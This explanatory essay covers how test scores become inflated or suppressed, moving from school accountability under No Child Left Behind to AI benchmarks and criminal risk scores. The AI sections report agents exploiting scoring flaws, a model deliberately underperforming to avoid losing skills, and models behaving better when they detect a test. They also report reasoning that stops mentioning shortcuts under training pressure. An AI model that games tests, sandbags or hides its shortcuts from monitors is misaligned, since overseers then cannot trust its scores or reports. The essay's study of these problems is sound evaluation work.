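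The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two tests cover the same material. If Texas taught something valuable that NAEP left out, the subtraction would wrongly treat it as inflation. Some of the improvement in Texas was also real, since fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the rest of the country. A few months before Klein's paper, another team at RAND, where Klein worked, had found that Texas did better on NAEP than other states with similar pupils. *RAND versus RAND*, an article in the education policy journal *Education Next*, describes how Klein's paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict the earlier one. Both findings can be true, because a state can do better than others on NAEP while its own test exaggerates how fast it is improving.

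A smaller study in the same paper is harder to dismiss. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the state tests and, a few weeks later, three others. Schools' average scores on the three other tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88), but their averages on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation with their averages on another mathematics test (0.02). A parent who used the state results to choose among these schools would have learned almost nothing about how they did on the other tests. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from them.

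### No Child Left Behind

George W. Bush, the governor of Texas, won the 2000 presidential election, and by the end of 2001 Congress had passed the No Child Left Behind Act. States that took federal money for poor pupils had to test reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Each state chose its own tests and set its own cut-off for "proficient". The required share of proficient pupils rose over the years to 100 per cent in 2014.

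The targets applied to the whole school and to each large enough group within it, including Black pupils, Hispanic pupils, poor pupils, those with disabilities and those still learning English. A school could fail because one group missed a target. If a school that received the federal money missed its targets two years running, the district had to let pupils transfer elsewhere. After a third year the district had to pay for tutoring, and after a fourth it might have to replace staff or the curriculum. Schools that kept failing faced restructuring, which could mean closure or a new operator.

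A target of 100 per cent made no allowance for pupils with severe disabilities, or for some pupils near any cut-off who will fall below it on a bad day. Many states planned small increases in the early years and steep ones close to 2014, which left the steep increases for later officials to achieve.

Congress also required the states to take part in NAEP every two years, which gave each state an audit test for its own scores. But the act set no penalty for a large gap between a state's own results and its NAEP results. If a state reported that most of its pupils were proficient when NAEP showed otherwise, the only consequence would be a loss of credibility.

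### How to raise a pass rate

Schools and states had several ways to raise the share of pupils above the cut-off, and only some of them involved teaching anyone more.

| Response | What pupils know | State pass rate | NAEP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Teaching only what the test covers | Rises on tested material, may fall elsewhere | Rises | Changes little |
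| Leaving weak pupils out of the test | No change | Rises | Rises only if NAEP leaves them out too |
| Lowering the cut-off | No change | Rises | No change |
| Cheating by staff | No change | Rises | No change |

Narrowed teaching is hard to judge because a test is supposed to influence what teachers teach. If a test covers fractions and teachers spend longer on fractions, that may be what the state wanted. It becomes a problem when teachers spend the extra time on features of one test, such as how it words its questions, or take that time from untested subjects. Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study with Koretz, recalls in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* that when states tested only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding ones.

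Schools and states can exclude pupils from test results by changing their official status. Texas left more pupils with disabilities out of its NAEP results during the 1990s, while the country overall left out fewer. It also held more pupils back a year, which raises a grade's average by keeping the weakest out of it. Klein and colleagues therefore suspected that even Texas's modest NAEP gains were slightly overstated. Other researchers found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods. No Child Left Behind required schools to test 95 per cent of each group, which made it harder to tell weak pupils to stay at home.

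States could also change the score required for proficiency. The federal statistics agency compared these cut-offs by finding the NAEP score equivalent to each one. It found that a student reading well below the proficient level in Massachusetts could count as proficient in Mississippi, and that fifteen states had lowered at least one cut-off between 2005 and 2007. Freddie Mac could recommend a cut-off of 620 to every lender because credit scores had a common scale. No Child Left Behind set one national target even though each of the fifty states had its own measure.

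The act had a similar effect on reports of school violence. States had to use their records of violence to identify "persistently dangerous" schools, and the number of reported incidents then fell almost to zero in hundreds of districts. In *Education Reforms Should Obey Campbell's Law*, Frederick Hess attributes the drop to schools that stopped reporting incidents.

### Pupils just below the cut-off

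Most of what a school teaches does not raise its pass rate. Suppose the cut-off is 50 and a school has time to give extra lessons to only one of two pupils. The lessons would raise the first pupil's score from 47 to 51, or the second's from 20 to 40. The second pupil would learn much more, but only the first would raise the pass rate. Extra lessons for a pupil who is certain to pass would not raise it either.

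*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined test scores in Chicago, which introduced its own test-based penalties in 1996 and came under No Child Left Behind in 2002. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The proficiency standard differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers had shifted their attention to pupils close to it.

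These gains may have been real. The teachers did what the rule rewarded, and an audit test would not have shown that the middle pupils' scores were inflated. But the pupils whom the act's name had promised not to leave behind lost out. A rule that rewarded each pupil's progress, or the average score, would have given schools more reason to teach them.

### Cheating in Chicago and Atlanta

Chicago also provided the best evidence on how often teachers cheat. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) examined every answer that pupils in third to seventh grade gave between 1993 and 2000, more than 700,000 pupil-years of data. One sign that a teacher filled in answers after the test is that the class's scores jump and then fall back the next year, because the pupils never learned the material. Another is an odd pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same run of correct answers to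 hard questions after getting easier ones wrong.

Strange answer sheets and sudden jumps in scores could each arise by chance, and in most classrooms the two were almost unrelated. Among the classes with the strangest answer sheets, however, the share with a sudden jump in scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt estimated from this excess that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. In a test, their method missed more than 40 per cent of the classes in which they had altered six answers for half of the students. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced the same improvement.

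In spring 2002, city officials helped the researchers test their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The suspected classes had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3, but their gain fell to 12.6 on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer sheets had gained 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1 on the retest. Both groups of teachers would have looked successful from the official scores alone.

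Cheating increased with the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it made pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. In weak classes, one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the rate of detected cheating by roughly half a percentage point per test, from a base of 1.1 per cent. In strong classes, which were at little risk from either policy, the rate hardly changed. The threat of probation had this effect even though the city did not dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation during these years. Teachers who cheated were most likely to do it for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, where a few extra marks could lift a child's score over the threshold.

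Teachers cheated less when cheating was harder. Classes that combined two grades, and so took two different tests at once, were 65 per cent less likely to show signs of cheating. Third-grade teachers, who could give the test to their own pupils, were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than other teachers. Using outside test administrators, as NAEP already did, would have prevented the most blatant forms of cheating at little cost.

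In Atlanta the cheating involved principals as well as teachers. The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011) began with a state scan of the 2009 answer sheets for wrong answers that had been erased and replaced with right ones. The state flagged classes whose number of such changes was more than three standard deviations above the state average. On a bell curve, about one class in 740 would be that far above average by chance. More than a fifth of classes were flagged in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

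The investigators interviewed staff and found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of those named confessed. Some had changed answer sheets, while others had read out answers or hinted at them by tone of voice. One teacher said that fear of punishment had led them to cheat and that the district was "run like the mob", according to KUNC's *Governor's Report Details Widespread, Organized Cheating In Atlanta Schools* (2011). The district had cleared the people accused in an earlier complaint and reprimanded the employee who made it. In 2015 a jury convicted eleven former educators of racketeering.

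The state had seen only high scores, and the district had won praise for them. According to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), the false results led schools to promote pupils who had not mastered the material and kept parents from seeing their children's real progress. A middle-school mathematics coach told the investigators that any sixth-grade teacher knew the scores from the elementary schools were inflated. Those teachers were in effect auditing the scores every autumn, but the district did not collect their findings.

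### What improved

The best evidence in favour of No Child Left Behind comes from NAEP, which also revealed the score inflation in Texas. Economists compared NAEP trends in states that already penalised schools for poor scores before 2002, where the act changed little, with trends in states where penalties were new. They estimated that by 2007 the act had raised fourth-graders' average mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, with improvements among both the weakest and the strongest pupils. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, particularly among groups that had traditionally done badly. The economists found no improvement in fourth-grade reading.

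A gain of 0.23 is large for a national policy. Klein and colleagues cite a similar effect, 0.25, on third-graders' reading from small classes in Tennessee, which required many more teachers. Because schools had no reason to coach pupils for NAEP, most of the gain is probably real learning. The comparison does assume that the two sets of states would otherwise have followed similar trends. The improvement among the weakest pupils conflicts with what Neal and Schanzenbach found in Chicago, but both findings may be right, since one city can differ from the country and Chicago's schools had been under pressure since 1996.

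The act also required schools to publish results separately for groups such as poor and disabled children, and schools could face penalties for those results. Previously, a suburban school with a good average could overlook a few dozen such pupils because their scores hardly affected it. For this reason, civil rights groups defended annual testing long after many teachers had turned against it. According to Education Next's *What To Do About NCLB*, 44 states had some form of test-based accountability before the act, and over 70 per cent of the public favoured renewing the federal law.

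The same policy can thus produce both inflated scores and real gains, and no one could tell from the state results alone how much there was of each. The same problem arises with AI benchmark scores when the questions are in a model's training data.

### The end of the 100 per cent target

Congress was due to revise the act in 2007 but didn't. As the targets rose, more schools missed them each year, including many that parents considered good. The failing label lost much of its meaning, and districts could not restructure so many schools at once. AEI's *Grading the No Child Left Behind Waivers* describes growing pressure on the federal government to update the act as the 2014 deadline approached.

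The Obama administration began granting waivers in 2012, and more than forty states eventually received them. A state with a waiver no longer had to get every pupil to score as proficient by 2014. In return, it had to adopt more demanding standards, concentrate on its worst schools, and consider pupils' progress when it evaluated teachers. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because its legislature would not require the use of state test scores in those evaluations. The old rules applied there again, and nearly nine in ten of its schools counted as failing.

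The waivers prevented that result elsewhere, but they left officials negotiating, state by state, the consequences of missing a target. One witness urged the Senate HELP Committee, which handles education, to address the act's "very real shortcomings" and make federal policy predictable again. In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act.

The new law kept the yearly tests, the separate results for each group and the 95 per cent rule. It dropped the 100 per cent target and the fixed sequence of penalties, and required states to judge schools by at least one measure besides test scores and graduation rates, such as how many pupils are often absent. States must still identify the lowest-performing 5 per cent of the schools that receive federal money for poor pupils, but they have much more freedom to decide what to do about them. A state cannot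 avoid this duty by lowering its cut-off for proficiency, because there is always a lowest 5 per cent. For the same reason, the list cannot show whether schools as a whole are getting better.

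## How AI evaluation scores are pushed up or held down

Schools under No Child Left Behind always wanted higher scores, but an AI company may want a high or low score depending on how people will use it. A high score on a coding benchmark attracts customers and investors, so the company has a reason to push it up. A high score on a test of whether a model can help someone break into computer networks may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to hold that score down. A company can face both pressures over the same model and for closely related skills, since a model that repairs software well is usually also good at finding weak points in it. Outsiders therefore have most reason to doubt high scores that help sell a model and low scores that help it avoid restrictions.

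### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text collected from the web, where people post benchmark questions along with the answers. A model trained on them may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can teach a model the test answers by accident, unlike the contractors in Texarkana, who taught them to pupils on purpose.

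Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for contamination by testing GPT-3 and several other models on datasets released before and after developers had collected the models' training data, allowing for differences in difficulty. The models did better on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have been in their training data, they rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Today's models are far more capable, but the comparison still works for any model whose developer discloses when it collected the training data.

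Some developers now search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The developers looked for identical passages and near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same substance in different words, because simple text matching misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. Test material can also reach a model indirectly, through datasets derived from a benchmark. Outsiders can rarely run such a check, because most leading companies keep their training data secret.

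Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how a test question loses its value:

usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is highest when the question is about as hard as the best models can answer. Exposure runs from 0 for a question that is new to developers and models to 1 for one that is completely familiar. A half-exposed question is half as useful as a new one of the same difficulty, and a question that every leading model can answer is nearly useless even if it has stayed secret. The formula is an assumption, not a measurement. If it is right, publishing a test's questions makes them less useful, though publishing how the test was made helps outsiders check it.

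### Practice on the type of question

Researchers agree that test questions don't belong in training data. They are less sure what to think of training on similar questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider acceptable or at least unavoidable. They examined 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but have had no further training as assistants. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, so the researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023. They fitted the formula

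accuracy = chance level + α × (log of training compute, above a starting point) + θ × newer,

where "newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones. The number θ is therefore the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same training compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

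Those leads, which look like two years of better engineering, almost disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra practice on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems. They also created a lead of about the same size by giving the practice only to copies of the older models, then removed it by training both groups.

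| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Memorized questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no lead when the researchers scored each model by which answer it rated the most probable continuation. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU, apparently because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

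Koretz and colleagues dealt with practice in schools by giving pupils a test nobody was preparing them for. Giving every model the same practice also makes a comparison fair, but it can't show how well a model will do on work unlike the test.

A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), examined models with further training in reasoning. These models beat their base versions by an average of 27 per cent on direct testing, but most of the gain disappeared once the base models had become familiar with the tasks. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept their lead, so some of the gain was real. A company whose customers want mathematics problems solved has good reason to train its models on such problems, and the resulting score is misleading only if someone takes it as a sign of broader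 ability.

The same doubt applies to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, argues that a company could have trained for it. The leading models that year had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's list contained only 14 tasks in that range. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and most were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could have bought similar exercises from a data supplier, trained its model on them and perhaps passed one or two more of the 14, which would have raised the model's horizon noticeably. A few tasks could greatly affect the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on tasks of one to two hours but failed all six tasks of two to four hours, and METR put its horizon at 59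 minutes.

The essay's author doesn't accuse any company of doing this, and worries more that it could happen unintentionally. Companies train models heavily on hacking and machine learning for commercial reasons, so the time horizon may grow faster than models' ability to do other long jobs. METR employees replied in defence of the trend, which looks much the same when researchers fit other curves to the data. One of the original study's authors nevertheless listed the small number and narrow range of tasks among the main reasons people read too much into the figure.

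### Publishing the best of many entries

A company can also raise a model's score without training it further. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess organizations rate players. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies entered many versions of a model under anonymous labels and published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

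Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also selects for luck, which is the failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. Suppose a company enters *N* identical copies of a model, and that chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then

expected best score = true score + 10 × (expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws).

When several copies of the same model are scored, the best score will be about 6 points too high with two copies, 15 with ten, and 20 with 27. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

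The site's operators dispute the size of the effect. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they point out that the margins of error on 1052 and 1069 overlap. They calculate that a company would gain only about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink as visitors cast new votes on the published model. They also think it is good to help a company find its best version. The overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that publishes its best result benefits from this random variation. But the operators are right that new votes remove the luck. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several versions in private, but marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

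If a developer has fitted its model to the tastes of Arena's visitors, collecting new votes does not correct for it. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. As that data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure what would happen on the live site. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after its own models seemed to appear less often than those of larger companies.

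Companies can make a similar selection across benchmarks. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama 4, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks, so no single version produced all the scores.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

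Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out a job by running commands and using software. An agent can sometimes change the conditions of its own test. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent receives a description of a fault in a real program and submits a repair, and automatic tests then check whether the program works. The submission can alter the environment in which the tests run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that a nine-line file can make nearly every test report a pass without any repair.

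Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated auditor that examines a benchmark's scoring, lists the weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only what a model under test could see and do. These programs got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. BenchJack found 219 flaws in all. In some benchmarks, an agent could read the correct answers.

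They then had a second AI system repair each benchmark, and ran BenchJack again. The repairs blocked nearly all the original tricks, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10 per cent on those four, and to zero on two of them. Others, including SWE-bench Verified, remained highly exploitable because the agent and the scoring software were not properly separated, a flaw that requires redesigning the benchmark.

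BenchJack was designed to cheat, so its results measure the opportunity to cheat rather than how often ordinary models do so. Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that two ordinary models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited scoring flaws without prompting in more than 30 per cent of some evaluation runs. They also describe IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers announced a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real repair in the program's history. Without those answers, its score is about 61 per cent.

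### Keeping a score low

A dangerous-capability evaluation can give a low score because the model lacks the ability, or because the evaluators did not bring it out. They may have given the model poor instructions, few tools or little time. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task on one try in five, that its tries are independent, and that one success is enough to pass. Then

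chance of passing = 1 − 0.8ⁿ for *n* tries,

which is 20 per cent for one try, 49 per cent for three, 59 per cent for four and 89 per cent for ten. If a policy trigger is set at 50 per cent, the fourth try puts the model over it.

The choice of tests also matters. A company that tests whether a model can find flaws in software, but not whether it can use them to break in, may miss the more worrying skill. None of this requires bad faith, because testing has to stop at some point, and staff who know that a high score will delay a release have little reason to spend another week trying to get one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders could not tell whether such an omission came from haste or from a wish to stay below the threshold.

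A model that completes a dangerous task in a sound test can therefore do that task, but a failure does not show that it cannot, because someone with more patience or better tools may still succeed with it. Anthropic's shift in the burden of proof took account of this, since a weak test should not convince anyone, but the company also judged the evidence itself. A limit on pretraining loss would create a similar temptation, because developers could very easily make that number look worse.

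### A car that recognized its test

Evaluators can run a test correctly and still get a false result if the thing they are measuring behaves differently during the test. American regulators tested cars' exhaust in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the car ran its emission controls in full. On the road, it could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

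The laboratory readings were accurate, so better laboratory instruments would not have helped. The test was the same every time, which made results comparable between cars but also made the test easy for software to recognize. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments, drove them on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

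### Models that recognize tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect an emissions test, but a language model may be able to recognise a test without anyone having planned it, because many evaluations look artificial. They may use invented company names or leave a password in an unlikely place. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to rate how likely each was to be a test. When one test and one real example were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

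Some models that recognize a test have changed their behavior in response. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and left a note in the files saying that developers would remove the models' arithmetic skills if they scored above 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34 per cent. When the note gave it a reason to do well, it scored 99 per cent. Nobody had told the model to fail, but the researchers had put the note where it would find it. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can hold down its own score to stay below a policy trigger, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real evaluations.

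In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research similarly found that models secretly took forbidden actions less often when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning. Good results on such a test therefore partly measure how well the model spots tests.

Current models still have this problem. In Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models, Fable 5.2 had the best score for behaviour and also showed the most evaluation awareness. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's newest models, has a separate heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but unlike the researchers in West Virginia, who took their measurements on the road, they often can't measure under real conditions. They can learn about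 a model's everyday behaviour by watching what it does for ordinary users, but few of those users will ask it to do anything very dangerous.

### Fewer admissions, more shortcuts

Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning look for signs of shortcuts, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. Google's report uses a small training run, not part of any product, to estimate what happens when training also puts pressure on the written reasoning. Over the course of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often, according to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring the model by counting those words would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

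Over the run, features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run without that pressure, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline. The decline was seen in only one small run, though, and a larger model might respond more or less strongly.

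The model's admissions were a proxy for its shortcuts, and they became a poor one when training put pressure on them, as Goodhart's law predicts. Unlike in the schools, no person needed to decide to cheat. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and in this run a shortcut the model did not mention probably earned more than one it admitted. A company can therefore publish a false score in good faith. Punishing dishonest staff would not prevent this, though making the company liable for false scores might persuade it to check them more carefully.

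### Rankings that survive

A test can exaggerate how good models are and still rank them correctly, which is a good reply to much of this criticism of benchmarks. The best evidence comes from image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers had tuned their programs on the same two collections of pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and might only have adapted them to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

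The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

For each point that models gained on the old test, they gained slightly more than a point on the new one. The later models lost the least on the new test, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been fitting them to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they picked only the easiest new pictures, the models got almost exactly their old scores.

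Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, builds on this result in *Compass and certificate*. Koyejo argues that researchers use a benchmark as a compass, to tell whether they are making progress, while regulators and customers want a certificate that a system is good enough for some purpose. Scores that are all too high can still show progress, but they can't certify a system, because that depends on the level of the score. A developer who misreads a benchmark wastes some training, but if a regulator wrongly clears a system, the public may suffer. A company can try a product out before committing to it, while a regulator often has to decide on the evidence available before release.

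A policy that takes effect at a certain score needs the score itself to be reliable, not just the ranking of programs. Suppose a law had imposed duties on any image program with an accuracy of at least 75 per cent. At least 30 of the programs that Recht and colleagues tested would have met that threshold on the old ImageNet pictures, but none would have on the new ones, where the best scored 72.2 per cent. Both sets of pictures were collected under the same instructions, and the programs ranked in nearly the same order on each. Adjusting the threshold by a fixed amount would not work in general, because some programs' scores fall more than others. On CIFAR-10, the best program lost 3 points and the weakest lost more than 12.

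Koyejo also warns that rankings do not always hold. Testing models on new pictures of the same kind is a mild challenge to a ranking compared with contamination, or with training that prepares some companies' models for the test more than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some families of models looked clearly better than others until all of them were given the same practice. Rankings also become uninformative once every leading model is close to the maximum score. Koyejo cites a finding that nearly half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the best models.

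Legislators could write a rule that needs only a ranking, such as one covering the five most capable models. But as with the 5 per cent rule for American schools, the rule would always cover five models, even if all five were harmless or the sixth was dangerous. A company with a model near the cutoff would also have a reason to make it rank sixth.

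## Criminal risk scores: errors, fairness and overrides

A rule about the five most capable AI models needs only a ranking, but a parole board has to decide whether to release a particular prisoner. It can make a mistake by freeing someone who commits another crime, or by keeping someone in prison who would have caused no trouble. In the 1920s American researchers began to estimate these risks from old prison records. Parole boards, judges and prisons have since used many risk scores of this kind, and the fiercest dispute about the scores has been over whom their errors harm.

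### Burgess's parole table

In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, 1,000 from each of three prisons. He compared them on 21 factors, such as type of offence, nationality and number of associates (Schuessler, 1955, *Parole Prediction*). A man got one point for each category he belonged to whose members had violated parole less often than average, so a strong sign of success counted no more than a weak one. Burgess then grouped the men by their total and recorded how each group had fared. The original table covers 1,000 of the men.

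| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The rates rise steadily as the points fall, but the table improved predictions for individual prisoners only modestly. Predicting success for everyone would have produced 285 errors, one for each man who violated parole. Predicting failure for the men with six points or fewer, and success for the rest, would have produced 243, only 15 per cent fewer. The improvement was small because too many prisoners had middling scores, like the 287 men with seven to nine points, whose chances were not far from even. Schuessler cites an average improvement of 16 per cent for 22 published tables.

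Illinois began using such tables in 1933. Parole was unpopular because newspapers reported the crimes of paroled men and ignored the men who stayed out of trouble. In a speech, *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) said the only answer he knew to this was an "appeal to statistics". He also warned the parole board against using the table "too mechanically". A man in a group with a 30 per cent violation rate might be among the 30 per cent who violated parole or the 70 per cent who did not, and the board had a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's report and a hearing to help it decide which.

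Parolees from one prison were by then violating parole 24 per cent less often than predicted. Burgess credited careful selection, better supervision and more effective policing. Parole officers also received each man's predicted risk, and their job was to keep a bad prediction from coming true. Schuessler describes a check on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were about 13 per cent lower on average than a table compiled in 1938 had predicted. A table that overstates risk will keep people in prison unnecessarily. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin showed that Illinois could keep its predictions reasonably accurate by updating the table every year with recent parolees' results.

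### How a score becomes a recommendation

Few other states followed Illinois at first. By 1974 the US Board of Parole, later the Parole Commission, was using a "salient factor score" to help judge a prisoner's prospects (Hoffman and Beck, *Parole Decision-Making*, 1974). A higher score meant a lower risk. The version introduced in 1977 had seven items (Hoffman and Adelberg, *Salient Factor Score*, 1980). By 2002 the score had six, all about criminal history, and ran from 0 to 10 (U.S. Parole Commission, 2002).

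The board used a chart to convert the score into a prison term. Beck and Hoffman explain in *Reliability in Guideline Application* that one side of the chart showed the severity of the offence, the other showed the score, and each cell gave the customary range of months. In an early version, a car thief with a score of 9 to 11 would usually serve 12 to 16 months, and an extortionist with a score of 0 to 3 would usually serve 55 to 65. Examiners could depart from the range if they saw good reason.

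Charts like this one use bands, which hide some differences between people and enlarge others. The West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) converts a prisoner's total on a risk assessment called the LS/CMI into points. Totals from 20 to 29 count as high risk and add three points, and totals from 30 to 43 count as very high risk and add five. Prisoners with totals of 20 and 29 therefore get the same number of points, but a prisoner with a total of 30 gets two more than one with 29.

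COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons, draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them and criminal records supply the other answers, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organization. Northpointe kept the calculation secret. The score runs from 1 to 10 and shows which tenth of a comparison group a defendant falls in, so it is a rank rather than a probability. Scores of 1 to 4 are usually labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

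The Arnold foundation introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013 for decisions about release before trial. The PSA's published formula uses nine factors from a defendant's age, current charge and record, with no interview, to predict missed court dates and new arrests. Each jurisdiction draws up its own chart for turning scores into recommendations, such as release without conditions or release with regular supervision, so two defendants with identical scores can get different recommendations in neighbouring counties.

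### Harcourt's objection

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt attacked the whole approach in *Against Prediction* (2007). One of his objections is that predictions based on criminal records can feed on themselves, which he calls a ratchet effect. Suppose police watch two groups of equal size, one group commits 60 per cent of the offences, and arrests depend on both offences and police time. If the police divide their time equally, 60 per cent of their arrests will be in that group. If they then give it 60 per cent of their time, its share of arrests rises to 69 per cent. If they next give it 69 per cent of their time, its share rises to 77 per cent. Neither group's behaviour has changed, but members of the group that is watched more now have longer records and will get worse risk scores.

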